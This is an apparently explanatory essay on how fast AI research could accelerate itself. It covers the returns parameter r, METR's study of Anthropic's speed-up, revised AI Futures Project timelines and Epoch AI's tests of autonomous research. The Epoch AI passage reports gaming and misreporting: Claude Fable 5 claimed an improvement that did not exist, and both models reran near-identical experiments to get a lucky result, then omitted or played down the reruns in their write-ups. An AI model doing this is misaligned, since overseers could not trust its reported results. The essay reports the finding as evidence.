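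Each doubling of efficiency therefore requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and the amount of new work grows by the same factor from one doubling to the next. If AI does all the research, twice the efficiency also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the work gets done twice as fast. Dividing one by the other gives the time each doubling takes, relative to the one before:

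2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Each doubling, relative to the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 31 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 7.3 years |
| 1 | Equally long | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4.0 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 2.8 years |

If r stayed at 2 forever, the formula would give infinitely many doublings in less than three and a half years. Software cannot become infinitely efficient, so r must eventually fall. Progress could still accelerate for long enough to change AI enormously.

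Researchers have estimated r from the history of software. Epoch AI got about 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a middle estimate of 1.2 for AI, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes values below and above 1, so the evidence does not settle whether fully automated research would speed up or slow down.

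*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each extra ECI point raises the productivity of AI research. By the paper's rough calculation, progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips if each point raised productivity by at least 15%. It estimates that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since companies launched coding agents. Over ten points, that multiplies productivity by about 2.4, compared with about 4 at the 15% rate. On these estimates, the feedback was too weak in September 2026 to keep progress accelerating by itself, but Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

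Fast progress alone does not show that AI has reached that point. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares improvements in AI to infections, which spread if each leads to more than one other. Suppose a 10% improvement leads to a further 8% in the next round of development, then 6.4%, and so on. The gains shrink each time and add up to about 50%. If each gain instead led to a larger one, progress would not level off, though at first the two cases might be hard to tell apart. Companies that learn from each other's improvements could cross this threshold together even if none would cross it alone.

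### What could hold research back

An AI company that automated its programmers would soon have more experiments ready than it had computing power to run. Here too, waiting would limit the benefit of thinking faster. In the AI Futures Model, further improvements in coding matter less and less once computing power is the constraint, and the fastest scenarios depend on research taste instead. An AI with better taste could learn as much from ten experiments as its predecessor did from 100.

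Cunningham and colleagues list other possible bottlenecks, including data, chips for training, and the parts of research that AI still cannot do. If AI earns a lot of money, companies can buy more chips and data, but building chip factories and power stations takes years. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that AI might improve quickly at narrow tasks, such as making training more efficient, without improving nearly as fast at most other work.

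In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not provided strong enough evidence for it. Ideas usually get harder to find. Keeping up the historical growth in the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Progress also tends to stall at whatever part of a process is hardest to improve, and physical limits eventually apply. Huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains. In chess, for example, a program's rating has tended to rise by a fixed number of points each time its computing power doubles.

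Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, because r already accounts for that difficulty. Chip research came to need 18 times as many people, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. Ideas became harder to find, but much more slowly than chips improved. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer, since r can fall sharply when one input runs short. His demand for evidence is also reasonable, and in 2024 there was little direct evidence about how much AI was speeding up AI research.

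### METR's study of Anthropic

More direct evidence came in November 2026, after Anthropic had let METR's researchers examine internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment. Anthropic also shared scores for unreleased models, but METR did not try those models itself.

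Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. METR said it would not be surprising if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic had apparently made as much progress on tests in the past year as in the two years before.

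The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that other reasonable assumptions about test difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other companies' models, the figure was only 1.4. One possible reason is that the data understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

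METR's researchers guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. They confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more ideas. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The company as a whole was only about twice as fast, so if the staff's figure was even roughly right, most of the individual gains did not translate into faster development of the finished model.

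Outsiders cannot check the whole argument. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions. It reported finding no bottleneck holding back further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted much of that analysis too.

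METR also reviewed an August report in which Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under a twofold speedup, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's main study as showing that Anthropic has also crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

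Some forecasters had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, since Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier.

### The forecasts after the study

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This is a larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because faster employees still have to wait for experiments. The update also estimates that events were running five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

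All the forecasters involved now expect a SAR at some point in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give between a 35% and a 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of a SAR before 2029 at only 50%. The new forecast draws on several methods:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
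| Extending the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method shows that METR's result fits the model poorly. The forecasters run the model many times with different inputs, and even with Kokotajlo's inputs, AI sped up progress that much by November 2026 in fewer than 4% of runs. Keeping only those runs would leave fewer than 40 out of 1,000, and they might match METR's figure for the wrong reasons. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

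The methods are not independent, because most use Anthropic's data and METR's study influenced the forecasters more than any other evidence. If the true speed-up is 1.3 instead of 2, the case for 2027 is much weaker. The forecasters published quickly because they thought it was urgent, and they describe their analysis of why the model had been wrong as highly preliminary.

### Tests of AI working alone

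AI can make human researchers much faster without being able to replace them. To measure how close AI is to replacing them, Epoch AI tested whether it could carry out a research project alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method for the later stages of training a model. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that people had invented too recently for either model to have seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

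GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after correcting for the fact that it slowed training. Much of the method also seemed to be copied from earlier work. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model reported that it did. Both models repeated almost identical experiments so that one would produce a good result by chance, even though their own notes indicated that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 barely mentioned the repeats in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out.

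Newer models, which had probably seen the human method during training, did better but still fell short of it. This suggests that having the idea is only part of the difficulty.

Kirgis and colleagues had found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Agents did all the engineering needed to investigate two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

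These tests are small. Epoch AI used a single invention, and it chose one that had succeeded. Most ideas that human researchers try also fail, so a typical researcher with the same budget might not have matched it either. The tests are still serious evidence against expecting a SAR within months, because a SAR would have to choose worthwhile questions and report its results honestly without a person checking everything. METR's study also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers reported early signs that this might soon change.

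### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. When the group published AI 2027 in April 2025, its model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than AC, in 2027 or 2028. Its December 2025 model predicted that milestone in 2032. The group said most of the change came from better modelling of how AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, and less from new evidence about AI.

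The dates then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists faster growth in task length and the success of coding agents among the reasons.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

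A forecast date that moves by two years within eight months is imprecise, even though forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence. The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an AC would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

The group has also graded AI 2027 against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that the things the group could measure had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group later raised this estimate to 75%, and in August to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, events that take nine months in the scenario would take a year.

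The overall grade combines hits and misses. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion the scenario predicted. The best score on a well-known programming test was 74.5% in mid-2025, while the scenario predicted 85%. AI's effect on the speed of research was also well behind the scenario. METR's study is especially important because it suggests that progress on this measure, once among the slowest relative to the scenario, is now among the fastest. Lifland and Kokotajlo arrived at 65% by averaging by category, but averaging all the individual predictions would have given 75%.

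### Multiplying ten probabilities

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used a very different method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) and reached a very different answer. They listed ten things that would all have to happen before AI could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They then estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

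| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running AI costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Companies greatly expand the supply of chips and electricity | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
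| Problems caused by AI do not delay it | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying all ten gives 0.4%. The multiplication is correct, but small changes to the inputs have a large effect on the result. Ten probabilities of 80% would give 11%, and ten of 90% would give 35%.

People also tend to set such probabilities too low because they find it hard to imagine that all the earlier steps have succeeded. If AI were already cheap and learned faster than people, it could help design robots, which would make the fourth step much more likely than it looks today. Robots are necessary only because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included physical work, and a TED-AI would not need robots.

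The list is still useful because it covers what the AI Futures Project leaves out. Its last five probabilities multiply to 38%, so even someone who gave an 80% chance that the technology would be ready by 2043 would arrive at 30% if they accepted those five figures. The project's forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. Wars and pandemics are much less likely to interfere over one or two years than over twenty, but a deliberate slowdown could matter a great deal even in that shorter period.

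### From the best expert to large groups

None of the project's milestones meets the collective standard for most kinds of work. AC and SAR compare AI with groups, since a company would have to prefer the AI to a whole staff of engineers or researchers, but each covers only one line of work. TED-AI and ASI cover almost every kind of mental work but compare AI with individual experts.

Suppose engineers rated bridge designs on a scale where the median professional scored 50 and the best engineer in the world scored 70. An ASI would have to score 110. That is far above the best engineer, but the definition does not require an ASI to outperform a firm of 5,000 engineers.

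Forecasting when AI will outperform such groups would also require estimates of how many copies could run, how well they would work together and how long they would have to wait for results in the physical world. This could happen before ASI arrives, because millions of copies of a TED-AI might outperform large organisations before any single copy was far better than the best expert. It could also happen afterwards in fields such as medicine, where AI would have to wait for trials.

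Suppose someone gives a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028, and a 40% chance that such an AI would outperform large organisations at most mental work within the following year. The chance of both is then 20%. The project's forecasts include an estimate of the first probability but not the second.
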